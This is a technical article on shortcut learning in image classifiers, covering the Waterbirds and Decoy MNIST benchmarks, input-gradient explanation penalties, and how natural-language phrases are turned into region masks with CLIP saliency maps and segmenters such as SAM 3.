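# Training-time constraints on model attention and explanations written in natural language

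## Background: shortcuts, decision rules and saliency maps

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. This procedure does not distinguish features that define a class from features that only appear alongside it. If nearly every duck in the training pictures sits on water, detecting water works almost as well as detecting ducks. Researchers have tried to prevent this by having a person state what the classifier should base its answer on, sometimes in ordinary words such as "a photo of a bird", and building that statement into training. Many of these methods work by changing an explanation of the classifier, which is a computed estimate of which parts of the picture mattered. Changing the explanation may not change how the classifier decides, and the value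 of these methods depends largely on whether it does.

### The Waterbirds dataset

A standard test case comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds along their outlines from an existing photo collection and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or a landbird (everything else). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used the same method to build a harder version in which both figures are 100%. In both versions, the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

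| Images | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95%, training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds-100%, training | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 |
| Test set, both versions | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

A classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water, regardless of the bird, makes no mistakes on the Waterbirds-100% training set, and neither does a classifier that recognizes birds. The training data therefore don't indicate which of the two tasks the developer intended. Petryk and colleagues used this to turn the bird task into a background task by changing only the validation and test labels.

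In Waterbirds-95%, 240 training images contradict the background rule, which would score 95% on the training set and 50% on the test set. A large network can still rely on the background for most images, because it can fit the exceptions too. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network plausibly used the background for most training images and memorized the rest. Either way, training accuracy would not have revealed the failure, even broken down by group, because it was perfect in every group.

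### What it means to use the background

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a decision rule as the relationship between input and output that a model implements, and a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The input feature a shortcut relies on is a spurious cue. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to separate stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

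This suggests a definition in terms of interventions. A classifier uses the background if swapping the background, with the bird held fixed, changes its output. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the opposite condition formally. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, all else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

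f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases of probability zero. Taken strictly this is all or nothing, and a network that changes its answer on a handful of birds already fails. In practice researchers measure how often, or by how much, the output moves.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They pasted objects from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, onto backgrounds from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the comparison controls for visible cutting and pasting. Networks trained on the full database were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones, and networks trained on a nine-class subset were 13 to 22 points less accurate. For 87.5% of the objects, at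 least one background made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

Newer models still have this problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on objects pasted into 1,137 emptied scenes and graded each pairing by how unrelated the object was to the scene. Every model, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, was roughly 9 to 19 points less accurate on the least related pairings than on the most related. A minority of scenes, more often human-related ones, showed the reverse trend. Accuracy declined steadily when relatedness was measured using classifiers' visual features, but not when it was measured using word meanings or a taxonomy.

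The interventional definition does not specify what should count as Z. Veitch and colleagues treat this as a judgement for the analyst. Someone has to make that judgement, because a lake is some evidence that a bird is a duck, and that evidence may be useful in a birdwatcher's app even if it should be off limits elsewhere.

Waterbirds shows each bird on only one background, so its test set compares different birds across backgrounds, which is a weaker check than comparing the same bird on both. If the background does not affect a model's prediction for any individual bird, the model should classify landbirds as accurately on land as on water, apart from chance variation and provided the birds on each background are similar. But equal accuracy does not show that the background has no effect, because changes in opposite directions can cancel within a group. Veitch and colleagues make the general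 point that the statistical patterns invariance leaves in observed data are necessary for it but not sufficient.

### Explanations of a rule

A classifier's decision rule covers every possible input, while an explanation summarizes that rule, usually for a single input. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) treats every classifier as having an implicit decision rule and defines an explanation as something that provides reliable information about that rule for a given prediction. The paper argues that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behavior into line with that knowledge too. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and a saliency map displays those scores over an image.

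The simplest attribution method is the input gradient. Write S for the score a network gives to a class and xᵢ for one input value, such as the red intensity of one pixel. The input gradient at that value is

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a saliency map by taking its absolute value at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across channels if the image is in color. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The justification is that any smooth function is approximately linear close to a given point, and the gradient gives the coefficients of that approximation.

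Swapping a lake for a forest, however, is a large change. Suppose the score equals the smaller of 1 and w, where w measures the evidence for water, and a particular picture has w = 3. Slightly changing any water pixel leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero over the whole lake. Removing the lake reduces both w and the score to 0. The rule depends entirely on the background here, but the input gradient at this picture does not show that dependence. Ross and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that gradients can be too small to be informative for inputs far from the boundary between classes.

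Class activation maps work on a network's internal features instead of its pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid whose cells record how strongly some visual pattern is present at that location. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks that pool each feature map over the grid and then take a weighted sum of the results as the class score. If fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at one cell and wₖ is its weight for the class, the class activation map, or CAM, is

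M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

The values of M across all cells sum to the class score, apart from a constant term, so the map shows exactly how much the features in each cell contribute to the score. But each cell's features draw on a wide patch of the original image, so a high value over the bird may partly reflect the water around it.

CAM requires that particular architecture. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removes the restriction by replacing the weight wₖ with a gradient averaged over the grid:

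αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y), and L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y)).

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the evidence for the class. In a network of the type Zhou and colleagues studied, αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor, so the method reduces to CAM with the negative part removed. The maps are blurry. For example, Petryk and colleagues used CLIP to compute maps of 7 by 7 cells and stretched them over images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels.

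Attention weights differ from saliency maps because the network computes them while producing its answer and uses them to combine its features. The Attention Branch Network (ABN), which Petryk and colleagues used as a baseline, learns a map of attention weights, multiplies its features by the map and adds the product to the original features. A location with a weight of zero therefore still passes its features on unchanged, and a low weight does not guarantee that the network ignores that location. Vision papers also use "attention" loosely for any saliency map, including Grad-CAM maps and input gradients, which are not used to produce the prediction.

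### Measuring behavior and measuring explanations

Worst-group accuracy measures a model's behavior. On Waterbirds, it is the lowest of the accuracies for the four combinations of bird and background, usually the one for waterbirds on land. Average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a network given ordinary training with a strong penalty on large weights averaged 95.7% on test images but scored 21.3% in the worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, of which waterbirds on land are a very small part. Petryk and colleagues weight the four groups equally, so averages from the two papers are not comparable.

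Baseline accuracy also varies. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, 63.7% after they tuned the settings, and 73.1% in Petryk and colleagues' experiments. A gain of a few points therefore means little unless the baseline comes from the same study. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs a background label for every training image. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 86.7% for JTT, a method that needs such labels only for validation. Written instructions are appealing partly because they could work without these labels.

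Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined and the images in them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), changing the mix of species within the minority group noticeably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Pointing Game to compare attribution methods by their saliency maps. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object in question, and a method's score is its hits divided by hits plus misses. As Zhang and colleagues note, the score does not account for whether the model classifies correctly. It also ignores everything except the peak, so if the object is a bird on a lake, a map that peaks on the bird scores a hit even when most of its mass is on the lake. A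 method can also earn points from position alone, since always choosing the center of the image scored 69.5% on one of the paper's two datasets.

Petryk and colleagues report both measures for several classifiers. For the Pointing Game, they used RISE, a saliency method that treats the classifier as a black box. The percentages below are for three of their baselines, none of which received guidance about birds.

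| Training method | Worst group, 95% | Pointing Game, 95% | Worst group, 100% | Pointing Game, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.1 | 60.0 | 34.3 | 46.5 |
| Extra weight on the rarer class | 73.7 | 59.4 | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| ABN | 65.0 | 51.7 | 41.6 | 26.0 |

The same method has the lowest worst-group accuracy and the lowest Pointing Game score on Waterbirds-95%, but the two measures rank the methods differently on Waterbirds-100%. There, giving the rarer class more weight did not change worst-group accuracy but lowered the Pointing Game score by 20 points. ABN had a similarly low Pointing Game score and the best worst-group accuracy of the three methods, although its 7-point advantage is about the size of the standard deviation across ten training runs. A better-looking saliency map is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of a better decision rule.

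### From words to a constraint

A sentence has to be translated into quantities before a training procedure can use it, and there are three main ways to do this.

One way to guide a classifier with language is to turn words into image regions. A model trained on images and text together takes a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" and maps where it applies in each training image. Training then discourages the classifier from using evidence outside that region, for instance by penalizing input gradients there, an idea that goes back to Ross and colleagues. This method assumes that the misleading cue and the object occupy different pixels, which is not true in an example from Petryk and colleagues, where the task is to judge a person's age and race is the confounding factor.

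Text and tables have no such regions, so the written explanation becomes a constraint on feature weights (how strongly particular words or columns may influence the output). Ross and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care. A doctor could state the objection in one sentence that refers to a single column of the table.

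The remaining approach maps words to named concepts. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores concepts such as "webbed feet" or "water" and then predicts from those scores alone. A person can therefore delete an unwanted concept by name.

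## Penalizing input gradients

Ross and colleagues introduced a penalty that starts from a mask, in which someone has marked the input values that should be irrelevant to the answer in each training example. The penalty itself does not involve language.

### The loss

Suppose the model gives class k the probability pₖ, and let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask sets Aⱼ to 1 if input value j should be irrelevant for this example, and to 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

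L = Σ over examples [ −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)² ] + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The yₖ term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability. The λ₁ term is the explanation penalty. It takes the input gradient of the summed log probabilities, keeps the entries that the mask marks, squares them and adds them up. The λ₂ term discourages large parameters θᵢ and is common in ordinary training. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1000 in most experiments and λ₂ to 0.0001.

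An example without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so only part of the training set needs masks. If every value is marked, the penalty favors small gradients in general. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) relates this case to double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992. Each example has its own mask, so a corner pixel can be marked in one image and unmarked in another. The penalty discourages the model from using marked values but doesn't delete them, because a mask drawn by a person may be imprecise.

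Training requires a new explanation of each example at every step, so the time it takes to compute one matters. On images of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues took 0.000045 seconds to compute an input gradient and 1.54 seconds to compute an explanation with LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs for many perturbed copies of the input.

Developers usually choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. If those data contain the same spurious cue, the best-scoring model may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty have similar magnitudes. In their test, accuracy was also highest at that point. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the penalty outweigh the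 cross-entropy and reduced accuracy to chance.

### Why shrink irrelevant gradients?

One could instead reward large gradients in the relevant region. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a good model often has small gradients even on relevant features when an example lies far from the boundary between classes. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be, either, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that the saliency of a relevant feature has no upper bound. A model could therefore keep increasing its reward by scaling up its outputs.

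A reward also leaves the shortcut available, since a model can respond strongly to both the bird and the lake. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) makes this point, and its experiments include a penalty and a reward that both use Grad-CAM. The images showed handwritten digits or clothing, with a misleading square added during training. On the digits, the penalty raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 97.4% and the reward raised it to 96.6%. On the clothing, the penalty raised it from 58.3% to 78.6%, while the reward left it at 58.2%.

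### How confidence affects the penalty

Summing the log probabilities over all classes looks odd, because the sum does not depend on which class is correct. With two classes, the effect is easy to work out. Let z be the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for one class, leaving 1 − p for the other. Then

d/dz log p = 1 − p and d/dz log(1 − p) = −p,

and the two add up to 1 − 2p. By the chain rule,

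∂/∂xⱼ [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂xⱼ.

The penalty on a marked value is therefore λ₁(1 − 2p)²(∂z/∂xⱼ)². It is zero at p = 0.5, when the model is undecided, and approaches λ₁(∂z/∂xⱼ)² as p approaches 0 or 1.

Two more obvious choices have the opposite behavior, because their gradients shrink as the model becomes confident. If p is now the probability of the predicted class, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, and the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the logit. The table gives the factor that multiplies (∂z/∂xⱼ)² in the penalty for each choice.

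| Penalized gradient | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |
| Log probability of the predicted class | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Summed log probabilities | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training pushes most predictions toward high confidence, so a penalty that shrinks at high confidence would constrain the model less just as it settles on a rule. The choice seems to matter less than the table suggests. Ross and colleagues found that penalizing the gradient of the predicted class's log probability worked about as well but was slightly less stable, perhaps because that gradient jumps where the predicted class changes.

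In their conference slides, Ross and colleagues interpret the summed log probabilities as a distance from total uncertainty, because the sum is proportional to the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform guess. A model can therefore lower the penalty by becoming less confident, without ignoring the marked features, although the classification loss works against this. With more than two classes, the penalty can also miss a model's use of marked features. When the model is confident in class 1, the penalized gradient is approximately the sum of ∂(zₖ − z₁)/∂xⱼ over all the other classes k, so a marked pixel that raises the score of one of these classes and lowers another's by the same amount adds almost nothing to the penalty.

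### An example with two features

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how the shortcut arises and how the penalty removes it. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The true feature is x₁ = y, and in training the cue is x₂ = 2y, so either one identifies the class perfectly. The logit is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the cross-entropy for one example is log(1 + e^(−yz)). Its gradient with respect to the weights is

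−s · (yx₁, yx₂) = −s · (1, 2), where s = 1/(1 + e^(yz)).

Every example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero produces weights (a, 2a) for some positive a. On the training data the logit is

z = a · y + 2a · 2y = 5ay,

and the cue supplies 4ay, or four fifths of it. If the cue flips to x₂ = −2y, the logit becomes ay − 4ay = −3ay and the model gets every example wrong, even though x₁ still gives the right answer. The cue dominates because of its scale. With x₂ = By, the cue supplies B²/(1 + B²) of the logit, and the model fails on flipped cues whenever B is greater than 1.

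Marking x₂ as irrelevant helps, whereas the ordinary penalty on large weights does not, because it shrinks both weights in proportion. Since ∂z/∂x₂ = w₂, the explanation penalty adds λ₁(1 − 2p)²w₂² to the loss for each example. At the start, p is 0.5 and the penalty is zero, so the first step still goes in the direction (1, 2). As the predictions become more confident, the penalty pushes w₂ back down, while w₁ can keep growing. The total loss can approach zero only if the model becomes certain and w₂ goes to zero, and gradient descent with small steps leads there. The logit is then w₁y, regardless of the cue's value.

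Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found the same preference in noisier data. Their inputs contained a feature that perfectly predicted the label, a cue ten times larger that agreed with the label in about 90% of training examples, and 298 dimensions of random noise. A linear model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label only about 10% of the time. It used the cue for most examples and the noise to fit the exceptions, much as the Waterbirds network plausibly memorized its waterbirds on land. Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends toward the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin, and a large cue needs only a small weight.

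### Switching between two valid rules

Ross and colleagues first tried the penalty on 5-by-5-pixel images in four colors. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a color and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colors. In class 2, neither is true. A classifier can therefore use the corner rule or the top-row rule. A small network with two hidden layers learned the corner rule whatever its random starting point.

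When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples (5% of the dataset), but 50 (0.2%) were enough if every minibatch (the group of examples used for one training update) included annotated examples. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of annotations, the network used a mixture of both rules.

The evidence that the network switched rules is weaker than it looks. The researchers identified the rule by checking whether the largest input gradients fell on the corners or the top row, but the penalty acts on those same gradients. The network's predictions on pictures that satisfy only one of the two conditions would show which rule it follows, but neither class contains such pictures.

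A separate experiment that varied the amount of training data gives some behavioral support. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalizing the corners instead lowered accuracy on small training sets. This is consistent with the network switching to the top-row rule, which may be harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

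### Decoy MNIST

Decoy MNIST tests behavior more directly. Ross and colleagues made it by adding a 4-by-4-pixel gray square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training set, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 gets a white square and a 9 gets a dark one. In the test set, the shades are random.

Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the Decoy MNIST training set and 55% on the test set. The same architecture scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images. When the mask marked the squares in training, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST matched that 96%, although Ross and colleagues give no separate number for it.

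Later studies reproduced the improvement with their own setups. Friedrich and colleagues also restored accuracy to that of a network trained without decoys. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reported a similarly large gain but left more room for improvement. Its figures are averages over groups of test images.

| Test accuracy, % | No penalty | Gradient penalty | No decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
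| Ross and colleagues | 55 | about 96 | 96 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* | 63.9 | 92.2 | – |

In the last of these studies, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%. A newer variant, which limits how much the gradients vary when the marked pixels change, reached 94.7%.

Ross and colleagues found a similar effect in a small table that combined 4 measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset. Their network averaged 92% accuracy, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they penalized the input gradients for the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

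### Searching for other rules without masks

When nobody knows which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues use the penalty to produce several models that are accurate for different reasons, so that an expert can choose among them. They train a model without masks and compute its input gradients on the whole training set. In each example, they mark the values whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one. They often use 67%, which tends to mark 2 to 5% of the values. They then train another model with a penalty on the marked values, add the values with the largest gradients in that model to the mask, and repeat. The search ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing.

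On the color pictures, the second model used the top-row rule. The third, with a penalty on both sets of pixels, did no better than chance, but the penalty was so strong that this result may be misleading. On Decoy MNIST, one round of marking recovered the baseline test accuracy without anyone pointing out the squares, but by the last round some models had started to use the squares again.

Ross and colleagues wrote that a search ending in this way has covered the space of possible models. Ross later wrote only that it may have, and gave a simple case where the search fails. One class lies in the upper right quarter of a plane and the other in the lower left, so either coordinate alone separates them. The first model tends to use both coordinates, so the search marks both and leaves the next model nothing different to use. Ross instead trained two models together and penalized the squared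 cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Each model then used a different coordinate.

### If explanations are faithful

Ross and colleagues argue that constraining explanations should also change behavior, but this depends on the explanations being faithful. To support their faithfulness, they show that input gradients reveal dependencies they had built into the data. In the table of flower and cancer measurements, the gradients identified the flower columns as important, while LIME found only one important feature, from the cancer data.

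That check used a model trained without the penalty. The argument requires the stronger condition that gradients remain faithful after training to shrink them. This condition holds in the two-feature example because the gradient of the logit with respect to the cue is w₂ for every input. A neural network can also satisfy the penalty by using the marked feature through a function that is flat at every training example. In Decoy MNIST, the training squares come in only ten shades, 25 gray levels apart. A network whose output is constant around each shade and jumps in between could identify the digit from the square without incurring a penalty. Heo and colleagues proved for one family of models that zero gradients at the training points do not ensure insensitivity elsewhere without strong smoothing.

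The network in the original experiment did not do this; if it had, it would have failed on test images with random shades. Ross concludes from such experiments that gradient penalties change why a model makes its predictions. The test results support that conclusion for Decoy MNIST and the flower measurements.

The evidence from other datasets is weaker. Friedrich and colleagues applied the penalty to ISIC19, a collection of skin lesion images in which some harmless lesions have colored patches next to them. Their measure of how much the input gradients highlight the wrong region fell from 33.2% to 16.6%, but test accuracy stayed at about 88%. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested objectives that constrain attributions, using pictures of clothing with several kinds of added cue. On average, the match between the explanations and the clothing improved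 by up to 14 percentage points, and accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

The method also depends on having masks. In Decoy MNIST, the researchers added the squares themselves, so they knew which pixels to mark. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks can be difficult to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little on their own. In ordinary photographs, the irrelevant region has a different shape in every image, so someone has to outline it each time.

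## Turning a phrase into a region mask

A model trained on images and text can do this outlining automatically, given a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". Its output becomes a guidance map, which gives every pixel a value G between 0 (evidence here is not allowed) and 1 (evidence here is allowed). A region mask is a guidance map that contains only zeros and ones. Researchers usually get the map by computing a saliency map for a model such as CLIP or by running a segmenter, a model that outlines objects.

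### Saliency maps from CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a sentence into vectors of the same length. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Training pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. If u is the vector for an image and t the vector for a phrase, CLIP scores their fit by the cosine of the angle between them:

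s = u · t / (‖u‖ ‖t‖).

The score s rates the phrase against the whole picture, so it doesn't give a location. To get one, Petryk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to s instead of the usual class score. Their image encoder was a ResNet-50, and the resulting map G has 7 by 7 cells.

For Waterbirds, the maps for "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" were averaged to reduce noise. The values were also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All of this processing happens once per training image, before the classifier's training starts, and the finished classifier runs without CLIP.

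The grid limits how closely the map can follow a bird, because the map has only one number for each of its 49 cells of 32 by 32 pixels. A bird that fills a square of 64 by 64 pixels occupies exactly 4 cells if the square lines up with the grid. If the square is shifted by half a cell in both directions, it touches 9 cells, and more than half of their area is background. Stretching the map to the size of the image smooths the edges of the cells but adds no detail.

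### Outlines from a segmenter

Segmenters work at a much finer resolution. *Grounded SAM* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines two existing models. Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws boxes around the objects that match it. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on 1.1 billion masks, then outlines the main object in each box. SAM normally needs a point or a box as its prompt, so it cannot start from the phrase. Splitting the task this way also suits the available data, because boxes are less work to annotate than outlines.

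Ren and colleagues tested the combination on 25 small datasets without training on them. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining the right objects, was 48.7. Scores varied widely between datasets, with 84.5 for chickens and 77.9 for elephants, but 8.4 for parts of houses and 8.7 for rails. A developer can therefore expect far better masks for common animals than for railway tracks.

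Newer segmenters take the phrase directly. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object. It combines the image features with the encoded phrase, and each of a set of learned queries then produces one candidate object. Another output labels every pixel as matching the phrase or not, which is already a region mask. The training data included 4 million different phrases with 52 million masks.

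The benchmark released with SAM 3 also includes phrases for things that are not in the image. Its main score, cgF1, is the product of two measures. The first, pmF1, rates the masks on images that contain the named thing. The second is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers about whether the thing is present and the correct answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on the part of the benchmark with three human annotations per phrase. The estimated human score was only 72.8 because people disagree about what a phrase covers, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. SAM with boxes from a small version of Grounding DINO scored 3.3, and the best earlier system scored 24.6.

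Meta's *SAM 3.1*, a successor to SAM 3, still takes text prompts and mainly adds joint tracking of several objects in video, which matters little for a training set of still photographs. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) reports state-of-the-art pmF1 from Vision Banana, an image generator used as a segmenter. General-purpose models can also trace outlines. In *LLMSeg*, Hamdi (2026) had Gemini-3.7-Flash return the control points of a curve around each object, and ordinary code then filled in the curve. This method beat SAM 3 by cgF1, 53.9 to 50.1, on one standard collection of everyday objects, although SAM 3's outlines were more precise. It is also slow, taking two model calls per image for a first outline and up to 18 with corrections, so the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would need between about 9,600 and 86,000 calls.

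### Graded maps and hard masks

The penalty from Ross and colleagues uses a mask that marks the irrelevant pixels. Petryk and colleagues use a guidance map G that marks the relevant ones, so they weight the penalty at each pixel by 1 − G. A pixel with G = 0.6 gets 40% of the full penalty, whereas a hard mask would give it all or none.

Graded values suit a blurry map because they allow for some error at the edge of the bird, where a hard mask cut from a 7-by-7 grid would be wrong by up to a whole cell. They also weaken the constraint where it matters, since the lake next to the bird may keep a G of 0.5 and the bird's own tail may get part of the penalty. A segmenter's outline needs less of this tolerance, but when the segmenter selects the wrong object, the mistake applies at full strength.

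Petryk and colleagues treat G as an estimate of the probability that a pixel is relevant to the task, but Grad-CAM does not produce probabilities. If the largest value in each map is scaled to 1, a value of 0.5 only means that a cell is half as strong as the strongest cell in the same picture. The model is then fully allowed to use the strongest cell, however poorly the phrase fits the picture.

### Naming what to use or what to ignore

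A developer can name the thing the classifier should use ("bird") or the thing it should ignore ("water"). If the developer names the thing to ignore, the map for that phrase serves directly as the penalty weight. Naming the thing to use requires less knowledge. Petryk and colleagues assume that the developer knows what the task is about but not necessarily which cues are misleading. If the developer names "bird", the penalty covers everything outside the bird, including cues that nobody has noticed, but also any background that would have been legitimately useful. If the developer names "water", the penalty covers only the water, so the classifier can still rely on other cues that accompany waterbirds, such as boats or an open horizon.

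Errors in the map have opposite effects in the two cases:

| The phrase names | The map misses the thing | The map covers too much |
|---|---|---|
| What to use ("bird") | The penalty also falls on the bird | Some background stays available |
| What to ignore ("water") | The shortcut stays available | The penalty also falls on the bird |

Using both phrases and giving each pixel to the one with the higher score does not work well with SAM 3. *CoCo-SAM3* (Chen et al., 2026) points out that the model's scores for different phrases are not on a common scale, so a higher score for "water" than for "bird" at some pixel does not show that the pixel is water. The paper also reports that SAM 3's output varies when a phrase is replaced with a synonym.

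The same choice determines the effect of an empty map. A landbird in a forest has no water behind it, so an empty map for "water" is correct and adds no penalty. Every Waterbirds image contains a bird, so an empty map for "bird" is always a mistake. 1 − G then equals 1 everywhere, and the penalty pushes down the gradients over the whole image, including the bird. When one of their two prompts occasionally produced an all-zero map, Petryk and colleagues used the other prompt's map alone instead of averaging the two.

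CLIP's saliency map doesn't explicitly indicate when something is absent. Grad-CAM highlights whatever raises the similarity score, even if the score is low, so a picture without a bird can still produce a bright region for "bird". SAM 3 separately estimates the probability that the named thing is in the image and multiplies each candidate's score by it. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate that scores 0.8 is kept if the presence estimate is 0.9, because its final score is 0.72, but removed if the estimate is 0.1, which lowers the score to 0.08.

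A model's ability to tell whether the named thing is in the picture depends heavily on training. Carion and colleagues added hard negatives, which are phrases naming plausible things that are not in the picture. Increasing their number from 0 to 30 per image raised the correlation for presence from 0.44 to 0.68, while pmF1 barely changed (62.4 to 62.8). A model can therefore outline birds well and still outline something when there is no bird. The released SAM 3 reached a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

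### Where the masks go wrong

**Relational phrases.** An instruction often identifies an object by its relation to something else. Petryk and colleagues give "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table" as a phrase that CLIP may struggle with. SAM 3's designers restricted its text prompts to a noun with optional modifiers, and Hamdi measured its performance on longer descriptions. The scores below are the total overlap between predicted and true masks, as a percentage of the total area that either covers. RefCOCO contains phrases that single out one object among several, and ReasonSeg contains questions that require some inference.

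| Method | RefCOCO | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3, given the phrase directly | 42.0 | 9.9 |
| SAM 3, driven by Gemini-3.7-Flash | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| LLMSeg with Gemini-3.7-Flash | 71.2 | 71.5 |

In the second row, the language model proposes simple noun phrases, inspects the masks that SAM 3 returns and keeps the ones that fit the description. Relational phrases are therefore largely an engineering problem now. There are also specialized models, such as *InstructSAM* (2026), which was built for free-form instructions and beat the previous best system on one benchmark of such phrases by 1.5 points.

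"The bird, not the water" is a bad prompt because vision-language models handle negation poorly. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which CLIP scored 82% on affirmative queries and 3% on negated ones. One likely reason is that captions rarely mention what is missing. Only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection, contain a negation word. Detectors have the same problem. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) found that a partly modified detector still tended to respond to both "with" and "without" queries, with a false positive rate of about 62%. The paper's full method, which merges the negation and its object into one unit and gives the negation extra weight, lowered the rate to 47.7%. For a region mask, it is simpler to prompt for "water" and do the negation in the loss.

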